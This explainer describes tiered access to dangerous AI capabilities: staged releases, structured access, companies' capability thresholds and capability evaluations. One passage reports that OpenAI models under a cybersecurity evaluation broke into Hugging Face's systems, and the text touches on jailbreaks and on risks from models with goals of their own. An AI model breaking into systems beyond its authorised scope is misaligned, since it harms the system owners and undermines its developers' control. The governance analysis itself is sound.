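# Restricting Access to High-Risk AI Capabilities Through Tiered Rules

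## What tiered access is and where it came from

Tiered access means giving people different levels of permission to use an AI system because some of its abilities could cause serious harm if misused. A developer or a government decides which abilities count as high-risk, tests whether a model has them, and sets rules for who may use them and under what conditions. Most restrictions so far concern computer security and biology, where knowledge that helps a defender or a medical researcher can also help an attacker.

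On 9 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched two products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which use the same underlying model, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and anyone can use it. Mythos lacks those safeguards, as Gangwar reported in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026), and is available only to authorised organisations, which apply through a verification programme for either security teams or life scientists. The two products cost the same and perform almost equally well on tasks where the safeguards seldom intervene. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, according to the product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, where Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that Fable's safeguards interrupted.

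Arguments about AI release often treat two decisions as one: how capable a system may become, and who may use a given capability and on what terms. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) calls the first limit a capability boundary and the second an accessibility boundary. It describes two mistakes that come from confusing them: giving everyone each new capability by default, and restricting weak systems because of worry about the strongest ones. Anthropic had already made the first decision by the time it had a trained model, and Fable and Mythos are two answers to the second. The decisions still affect each other, since a developer that believes it can restrict a capability has less reason to avoid building it.

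### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. A frontier model from 2019 would fall far short of that level today. A dual-use capability is one that can be used for both legitimate work and serious harm. Finding software flaws is the standard example, because someone who finds a flaw can repair it or use it to break in.

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has a copy of them can run and alter the model without permission. Developers of restricted models therefore keep the weights on their own servers and offer hosted access, in which users type into a website, or programs send requests through an API (application programming interface), and receive only the answers. A developer who hosts a model can watch how people use it, limit requests, cut off accounts, improve the protections later or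 withdraw the model. Toh and Jain point out that the developer loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy. An access rule can therefore do very little to control an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

Safeguards are measures that reduce misuse of a deployed model. Developers train the model itself to refuse certain requests, and outside the model they use measures such as automated filters, monitoring and account bans. None is perfect, and users keep looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or arranging requests that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

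### The four steps

Whoever runs a tiered regime has to define the capability that matters, test models for it, restrict access where the tests find it, and oversee the result. These four steps condense a five-part list in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, asked developers to settle limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability.

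METR's example was biological weapons. Suppose the concern is that a future model could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols in detail. The developer first commits to treating that ability as a limit and to testing its systems for it. If the tests find it, the developer should not deploy the model, even internally, unless usage restrictions, monitoring or very reliable refusals prevent users, including its own staff, from getting such help. Security must also be strong enough that no malicious actor could steal the weights. If it is not, the developer should secure them as well as possible and build no further models with such abilities until security is strong enough. Oversight then means that outsiders can check whether the developer is keeping these commitments, and that nobody rewrites them in haste or in private.

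Everything after the first step depends on the tests, which METR acknowledged were the weak part. The science was very new, and METR saw no assurance that anyone could build tests that catch early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms. It also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation.

### Restriction by model, request, user and country

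The third step can take several forms, and a regime usually combines them. The bluntest is restriction by model, in which the developer withholds a whole system from the public. Anthropic did this with its first Mythos-class model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Such a rule denies the model to everyone else, including people who want it for harmless work such as bookkeeping.

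Restricting individual requests avoids much of that drawback. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it opened a model of this class to the general public but had a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer queries on some topics. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) listed these as certain requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions on average and acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. Such errors are hard to avoid because a security engineer and an attacker may well send the same request.

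Restricting access by user addresses that problem because the developer assesses the person instead of the wording of the request. The verification programmes for Mythos 5.2 work this way. The developer has to check who applicants are and what they do, and monitor them to some extent afterwards. Anthropic, for example, requires customers by default to accept 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring.

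Restriction by country came abruptly. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, Anthropic then cut off all its customers, including Americans, to avoid the difficulties of complying. A developer can enforce a rule only if it can tell whom the rule covers, and checking where requests came from would not have shown Anthropic which users were foreign nationals.

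### From GPT-2 to the first safety framework

Tiered access predates the models it now applies to. In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights), trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in text. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model because it feared misuse, such as misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated abuse or spam. It released a much smaller version, called the decision an experiment, and said it was not sure the decision was right.

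The experiment became a staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes four versions released over nine months: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Between stages, OpenAI looked for signs of abuse. It also gave four research institutions early access to the larger versions, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface, so that they could study misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text. In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the version already released, could still change its plan for the last stage.

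Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, and OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to publish the full model. That is a fair argument for the final release, but it doesn't show whether the earlier ones were safe. OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the monitoring covered public forums and, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged, capable groups such as state agencies are much harder to observe.

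Withholding the weights did not keep the capability scarce for long. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It had expected this in February, and claimed only that the delay would limit who could publish such a model first and give people time to discuss the implications. Critics objected less to the delay than to how OpenAI presented it. The digital-rights group EFF left open whether withholding the model was correct, but thought the release strategy could have been much better and warned against hinting at dangers without backing them up. GPT-2 provided a way to spread a release over time, and its research partners were an early form of the vetted user. However, OpenAI lost its remaining control over the model once it had published the last file.

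Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, took up that weakness in *Structured Access* (2022). He observed that a model is both information, a file that people can copy and inspect, and a tool that people can use. People debating publication had treated models as information and argued over which files to share and which to conceal. Shevlane thought this could not work for dual-use technology, because a user knows either too little to use the technology at all or enough to use it for anything, including harm. Information also spreads, and whoever shares it cannot take it back. He did not count GPT-2's release as structured access, partly for this reason and partly because holding back the larger versions was a very imprecise control, since a smaller model is worse at everything, not just at propaganda.

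His alternative was to let people use the tool while withholding the information. This requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may do what with the system, through technical design or procedures such as vetting. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing the use controls or rebuilding the system without them. His early example was OpenAI's next model, GPT-3. Approved users reached it through a website or an API, and OpenAI sorted uses into those it considered safe, those it banned, such as spam, and those it judged case by case. Shevlane noted that a developer could also sort users and offer them tiered access.

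Shevlane also addressed the objection that this approach concentrates power in the hands of developers. He answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. He also argued that a person who downloads an openly released model can use it as they like but gains no say over how others use it, and so no part in any collective decision about the technology. That is true, but it does not help people when the developer alone still decides, and in 2022 the outside governance he described was mostly a proposal.

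Irene Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report on GPT-2 and later moved to the AI company Hugging Face, supplied a map of the options. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged them in six levels:

1. fully closed
2. gradual or staged release
3. hosted access, through a simple interface on the developer's servers
4. access through the cloud or an API
5. downloadable
6. fully open, with training data and code as well as weights

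The more open a release is, the more easily outsiders can audit and study the system, and the harder its risks are to control. Her more useful point for tiered access was that gating, or choosing who gets in, is a separate decision from the level of openness. A developer can gate an API or a download, though gating a download is unreliable because recipients share files. Release plans can also fail quickly. The developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion offered hosted access first, and somebody leaked the weights 12 days later.

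Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, worried that a single gradient from closed to open suggests each step outwards permits proportionally more. They preferred to ask which part of a model a developer shares, what people may do with it, and which group receives it. The November 2026 release supports their view. Fable and Mythos sit at the same point on the gradient because Anthropic hosts both, but they differ in safeguards and in who may apply.

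All of this concerned how to restrict a model, and the first safety framework added a rule for when to do so. A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking levels of capability to tests, safeguards and decisions. Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish one, and it credited the idea to the Alignment Research Center, METR's parent organisation at the time. Anthropic (2023) put version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September 2023. The policy defined AI safety levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Level 2 covered the models available at the time. Level 3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate on their own. Each higher level required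 stricter security for the model weights and stricter deployment measures, and Anthropic committed to pausing if its models outgrew its ability to comply.

The comparison with textbooks made the threshold relative. A model could drop to a lower level if defences improved or if dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere. Anthropic did not count the release of equally dangerous language models by other companies, because each developer could then use the others as an excuse.

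Toh and Jain complain that such frameworks specify what a developer must do as capability rises but give little guidance on who downstream may have access to that capability. Anthropic's verification programmes now partly fill that gap for Mythos, and Anthropic decides who qualifies.

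## How developers define high-risk capabilities

A capability threshold is a defined level of ability at which a developer or government requires stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve AI developers that have published safety frameworks, and puts thresholds first among the frameworks' shared features. The twelve include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each of these companies writes its own thresholds, judges when a model has crossed one, and can revise them later.

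### The parts of a threshold

A threshold combines a threat, an actor who might carry it out, a level of uplift and a required safeguard. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task, compared with other available tools. In the High threshold for biology and chemistry in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the threat is a known kind of biological or chemical weapon, and the actor is a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The uplift is "meaningful counterfactual assistance", which OpenAI measures against unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. If a model crosses the threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before releasing it outside the company, and security controls to protect its weights.

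Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, based on who would be using the model. The lower one concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make a known kind of weapon. The higher one concerns a well-resourced team that wants to develop a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Anthropic has in mind a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. A model crosses this threshold if it can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists in the world whom such a team would otherwise need to recruit. A model could greatly help someone with basic training while adding very little to what that team already knows.

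The companies also measure uplift from different starting points. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI, and for new weapons, Anthropic uses a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. A fixed starting point helps because if a company compared each model only with the previous one, small improvements could add up to a dangerous level without any one of them counting as much uplift.

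Developers do not set thresholds for every danger. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework because it did not meet these criteria, and said it would address persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation but calls it exploratory.

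The required safeguards connect a threshold to access tiers. For its lower biological threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain classifiers, which are separate automated filters that detect requests or answers in a restricted category, and access controls that exempt trusted users from them. OpenAI accepts "trust-based access" as one possible argument that a release is safe enough. The argument is that the people who receive the model will not use it to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind may skip its full assessment when it gives a model to a small group of trusted testers, if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. So a company can still release a model that has crossed a threshold, and it may have reason to release it to different people on different terms.

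### The current texts compared

The table uses a few technical terms. A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Google DeepMind's security levels follow a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, for protecting model weights. Level 5 is the strictest, and level "2+" adds measures against insiders and well-resourced groups that are not states. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

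| Area | Threshold | What the model can do | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Anthropic: none | No definition | Nothing under this policy |
| Cyber | OpenAI: High | Removes "existing bottlenecks" to scaling cyber operations, for example by running whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" automatically, or by finding and exploiting useful software flaws automatically | Security controls; misuse safeguards before outside release; safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
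| Cyber | OpenAI: Critical | Without human help, finds and builds working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems"; or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls of a Critical standard |
| Cyber | Google DeepMind: Cyber uplift level 1 | Gives enough uplift with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Security level 2+; safety case and internal review before outside release |
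| Biology | Anthropic: non-novel weapons | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, potentially catastrophic weapons | Protections at least as strong as the present ones, including classifiers and access controls |
| Biology | Anthropic: novel weapons | Can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that now limits the development of new catastrophic weapons | The same protections over a wider range of uses; advice to policymakers on detection and response |
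| Biology | OpenAI: High | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Security controls; misuse safeguards before outside release |
| Biology | OpenAI: Critical | Enables an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector"; or, once connected to equipment, completes the engineering or synthesis of a threat without human help | A halt, as for cyber; work on public policy and pandemic preparedness |
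| Biology | Google DeepMind: CBRN uplift level 1 (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear) | Gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | Security level 2+; safety case and internal review before outside release |
| AI research | Anthropic: automated R&D | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five; or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Research on extreme security; central logs of AI development; alignment assessments; a published risk report with outside review |
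| AI research | OpenAI: High | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 | Security controls |
| AI research | OpenAI: Critical | Is a "superhuman research-scientist agent"; or yields a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt, as for cyber |
| AI research | Google DeepMind: ML R&D acceleration level 1 | Has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | Security level 3; safety case and review before outside release and high-risk internal use |
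| AI research | Google DeepMind: ML R&D automation level 1 | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost | Security level 4, if the whole field adopts it; the same case and review |

Anthropic's main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets no level of cyber ability at which restrictions have to start or below which they could end, even though the company's best-known restrictions concern computer security. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that earlier versions of the policy listed cyber operations as a subject under assessment. Version 3.0 removed the references without explanation, and Williams and Freund guess that Anthropic had come to think such risks unlikely to be catastrophic. Weeks later, the company was withholding Claude Mythos Preview from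 the public because of what it could do to software. Anthropic does have other policies, including a separate document for its legal duties.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union, but says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The newer framework has three capability tiers, and the upper two largely repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical wording for cyber and biology. It also covers manipulation and loss of human control over a model. Its definition of harm includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI can therefore have to assess a risk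 under the newer framework that is too small to count under the older one.

### Where the same model gets different labels

GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is the first model that OpenAI has classed as Critical in cybersecurity, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra met it. As evidence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model built an attack that escaped from a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer. The model also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

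OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to exploits in "many" critical systems, so someone has to decide how many that is. Experts disagreed about the wording in July, when OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was treating its newest model at the time, GPT-5.6, as High. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that if the break-in did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought Critical might require a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control over the core of an operating system. The threshold's phrase "of all severity levels" also allows for that reading.

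If Anthropic had built Astra, the model would not have crossed any cyber threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind would have asked whether Astra's help with attacks added expected harm "at severe scale". Google DeepMind has only one cyber level, so if GPT-5.6, Astra's weaker predecessor, had already reached it, both models would have received the same label.

The label also does not settle what happens next. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for a halt to development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In August OpenAI paused the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. OpenAI later explained that it had also paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and had held back certain larger training runs for longer. Smaller-scale work continued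 under tighter controls. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting it. Astra was on sale sixteen days later, with its most advanced cyber abilities reserved for a smaller group. The threshold delayed the model and led OpenAI to strengthen its protections, but OpenAI itself decided what those protections had to achieve and whether they had achieved it.

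For AI research, the differences between definitions are easier to calculate. A model that doubled the pace of AI progress would cross Anthropic's threshold if automation was a plausible cause and the trend seemed likely to accelerate further. Google DeepMind could well call the change substantial. OpenAI's Critical level requires progress five times as fast as in 2024, unless the model already qualifies as a superhuman researcher. A model that could do the work of every researcher at four times the cost of employing them would meet Anthropic's definition, which allows up to five times the cost, but probably not Google DeepMind's, which requires roughly comparable costs.

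Because progress compounds, doubling its rate more than doubles a year's gains. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold increase overall. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, which gives an increase of 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18. Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision excludes cases where AI tools greatly speed up progress but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged, because Anthropic wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration.

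Outside critics mostly object to developers applying these definitions themselves. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises OpenAI for never defining what makes a research agent superhuman. It adds that by the time OpenAI released GPT-5.5, outside organisations had evaluated the model's biological and cyber abilities but not its capacity for self-improvement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a generally favourable review, also criticises reliance on internal judgement. The governance section of Google DeepMind's framework is a single paragraph that names no person or committee.

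### Thresholds in words and in numbers

Nearly all of these thresholds are qualitative. They depend on words such as "meaningful", "significantly" and "severe", which two careful people can apply differently. A quantitative threshold would set a limit on risk, such as a maximum annual probability of an attack that kills more than a certain number of people. Outsiders could then compare companies and see where they disagree. OpenAI's definition is partly quantitative because it specifies a size of harm, 50 deaths, but it gives no probability.

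An invented example shows why companies hesitate to go further. Imagine a model that could help people make a biological weapon. The expected number of additional deaths per year is:

attempts per year × increase in the chance of success × share of attempts that get past the safeguards × deaths per successful attack

None of the numbers below is an estimate of any real model.

| Hypothetical input | Low | Middle | High |
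|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| Increase in each attempt's chance of success | 0.1 percentage points | 0.4 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| Share that get past the safeguards | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Deaths per successful attack | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| **Expected additional deaths per year** | **0.02** | **40** | **50,000** |

In the middle column, 10 × 0.004 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 40 deaths. The high answer is 2.5 million times the low one, although no single input varies by more than a factor of 100. All four inputs are unlikely to be at their worst at once. But even if only the third is uncertain and the others stay at their middle values, the answer ranges from 4 deaths to 200.

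A rule could forbid release if the yearly risk of an additional attack with more than 50 deaths exceeds 1 in 1,000. With the middle values, the risk is 10 × 0.004 × 0.1, or 4 in 1,000, so the company could not release the model. If the safeguards stop 99% of attempts instead of 90%, the risk falls to 0.4 in 1,000 and it could. A company under commercial pressure would have an incentive to believe the 99% figure. The calculation is still useful because it shows which assumption the decision depends on, and critics can then challenge that assumption. Somebody who judges a model's uplift to be "meaningful" has made similar assumptions without writing them down. However, a numerical limit can't replace judgement when people have to guess most of the inputs.

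How much a model raises attackers' chance of success also depends on what else they can use. If they could get three quarters of the same help from a competitor's unprotected model, the increase caused by this model would fall from 0.4 to 0.1 percentage points, and the expected deaths from 40 to 10, although the model itself would be no less dangerous. Companies call this added risk marginal risk. All three companies now allow for it in some form, although Anthropic's first policy did not count other companies' models. Google DeepMind may consider competitors' weaker protections when it judges whether a release is acceptable. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it confirms that a competitor has released a high-risk model without comparable ones, but it must say so publicly, stay more protective than the competitor, and judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise. Anthropic may also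 use the argument, but if it plays a major role in a decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report that contains it.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Other companies' behaviour was also Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its policy. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause if its protections fell behind its models.

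In its place, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. For the more dangerous thresholds, it recommends that every frontier developer present a strong argument that its models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, and that developers protect their model weights to roughly RAND's security level 4. It does not commit to meeting these standards if other developers don't.

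Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors are containing the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment covers the case Anthropic says it is preparing for, in which several companies are closely matched and one of them is careless. In that case, it promises only to seriously consider a pause.

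Version 3.0 also added two kinds of publication. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and Anthropic publicly grades its progress toward them. The goals are not binding, but the company says it will try not to weaken them merely because it has failed to meet them. Anthropic says that by April it had met two of the goals and replaced one of those two with more detailed goals. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the dangers of Anthropic's models, the protections in place and why the company thinks the benefits justify the risk. They cover some models that only its own staff can use. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

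Anthropic mainly argues that the risk to the world depends on all developers together. If one careful company stopped, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. When it announced the change, Anthropic also said that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Models passed most of the quick biological tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. It added that governments had moved slowly and that no single company could provide some of the protections it would eventually need, since RAND considers its highest level of security impossible at present. Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

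According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also saw a bad incentive in its old policy. Crossing a threshold would have brought expensive requirements or a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. Its AI research threshold illustrates the problem. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the level then in force, which was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that level and kept only a much higher one. Crossing the old level would have required Anthropic to make a full case that it had reduced the risk from models with goals of their own to an acceptable level. Anthropic had already published a report on that risk for Opus 4.6, so it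 did not avoid the work, but it removed the obligation shortly before it would probably have applied.

Williams and Freund at first viewed the new policy rather negatively but became more positive as they studied it. Their main concern was that without a promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have sent a signal that governments and the public could hardly ignore, and they doubt that admitting to high risk in a report would have the same effect. They worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments and cite Anthropic as the reason. They also argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic ought to push harder for regulation.

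Williams and Freund give several reasons why the loss is smaller than it looks. Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and since its second version the old policy had allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent protections. But many people understood the promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them, which is why some of them now trust its commitments less. Williams and Freund conclude that it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise the company would not follow in practice.

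That seems right as a judgement about honesty, but it doesn't make the new policy a good substitute for a limit on what the company may do. Much depends on whether outsiders can check the reports. Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review of any report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

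## Testing whether a model has crossed a threshold

Developers cannot test most thresholds directly, because it would be irresponsible to have a novice try to build a biological weapon with a model's help, or to let a model attack a real power grid. They instead give the model safer tasks that require similar skills and infer from its scores what it could do in an attack, which takes a lot of judgement. Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, OpenAI gave a model its first High rating in cybersecurity in February 2026, and Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public that April. The company had not first shown that its model had crossed a formal threshold in any of these cases.

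### From proxy tasks to a decision

Evaluators first break a threat into the skills it requires and find a task that tests each one. OpenAI explained how it does this for cybersecurity in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers a model built for programming. The company examined past attacks that had done severe harm and chose a test for each of the three skills they had all required: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. In biology, OpenAI asks the model questions about laboratory work, particularly tacit knowledge, which people learn in the lab and seldom write down.

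The testers then have to draw out everything the model can do, which they call elicitation. A low score means little if the model refused to answer, lacked the right software or stopped early. On OpenAI's tacit-knowledge questions, the earlier model GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, so its score understated its ability. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes another remedy, a "helpful-only" version of the model without safeguards.

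Test results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. Counting the best of many attempts makes sense if an attacker could keep trying unnoticed. An average of single attempts is more informative if a few failures would give the attacker away. OpenAI uses the first method for attacks on simulated networks and the second for flaws in web applications.

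Evaluators also need something to compare a model's score with. OpenAI had 19 scientists with PhDs answer 108 questions about errors in published laboratory protocols. The median scientist scored 42%, and every model in the comparison did worse. On 350 virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, every model beat the median expert's score of 22.1%. OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology despite these mixed results. This is consistent with the threshold, which concerns novices, because a model that falls short of an experienced scientist may still help a beginner a great deal. However, comparisons with experts can't show whether a beginner could use the model's answers.

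Finally, the developer needs a safety margin, since users may get more out of a model after release than the testers did. OpenAI uses "canary thresholds", which are scores that suggest a High capability but don't prove it. A model that reaches all of them could still fail against a well-defended target, so OpenAI considers them "necessary but not sufficient" for High. The company's leaders and its internal Safety Advisory Group review the scores alongside other evidence and decide whether the model qualifies as High.

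### When a developer cannot rule a threshold out

If a model fails a test of a dangerous skill, the developer can conclude that it has not crossed the threshold, provided that the threat requires that skill and the testers tried hard to make the model succeed. Passing is less conclusive, because a real attack involves more than the test does. A developer can therefore lose its evidence that a model is safe long before it has proof that the model is dangerous. In the meantime, it has to decide whether it would be worse to restrict a safe model or release a dangerous one.

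When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its policy required Level 3 safeguards for any model that had reached the relevant threshold, and for any model that the company had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below it. Anthropic had made that determination for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but not for Opus 4, so it applied the Level 3 safeguards. It ruled out the need for the next level of safeguards. It continued testing and said it might remove or adjust the Level 3 safeguards if the model turned out to be below the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had begun preparing these safeguards because it expected a future model to need them. Releasing Opus 4 with them also gave the company a chance to practise using them.

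Some of the evidence came from a small controlled trial reported in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had the model, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. The trial scored only written plans, and someone with a better plan would still have much to do before acquiring a weapon.

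By September 2026 Anthropic was more definite. It judged that the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower of its two biological thresholds, which covers known weapons, but not the higher one, which covers novel weapons. It held the second judgment "with some uncertainty".

### Uplift in a real laboratory

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without a model, and the biological thresholds concern this difference. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported a laboratory uplift study in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI models or a group that had only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic material.

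Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the whole process. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

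That range includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling. Only nine people in total finished, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect on the whole process. It is still good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, and a reason to be careful with trials that only score written plans. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Laboratory trials take months, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 about ten weeks apart, so these trials will usually describe a model that its developer has already replaced.

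### OpenAI's first High rating in cybersecurity

Computer attacks are easier to simulate than laboratory work, so OpenAI had more direct evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex. The table compares the model with its predecessor. The last three rows come from Irregular, a security company that tested a near-final version of it for OpenAI.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
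| CVE-Bench | Find and exploit real flaws in web applications without seeing their source code | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | Carry out a complete attack on a simulated network | 53% | 80% |
| Irregular: network attacks | Explore and attack networked systems | 68% | 86% |
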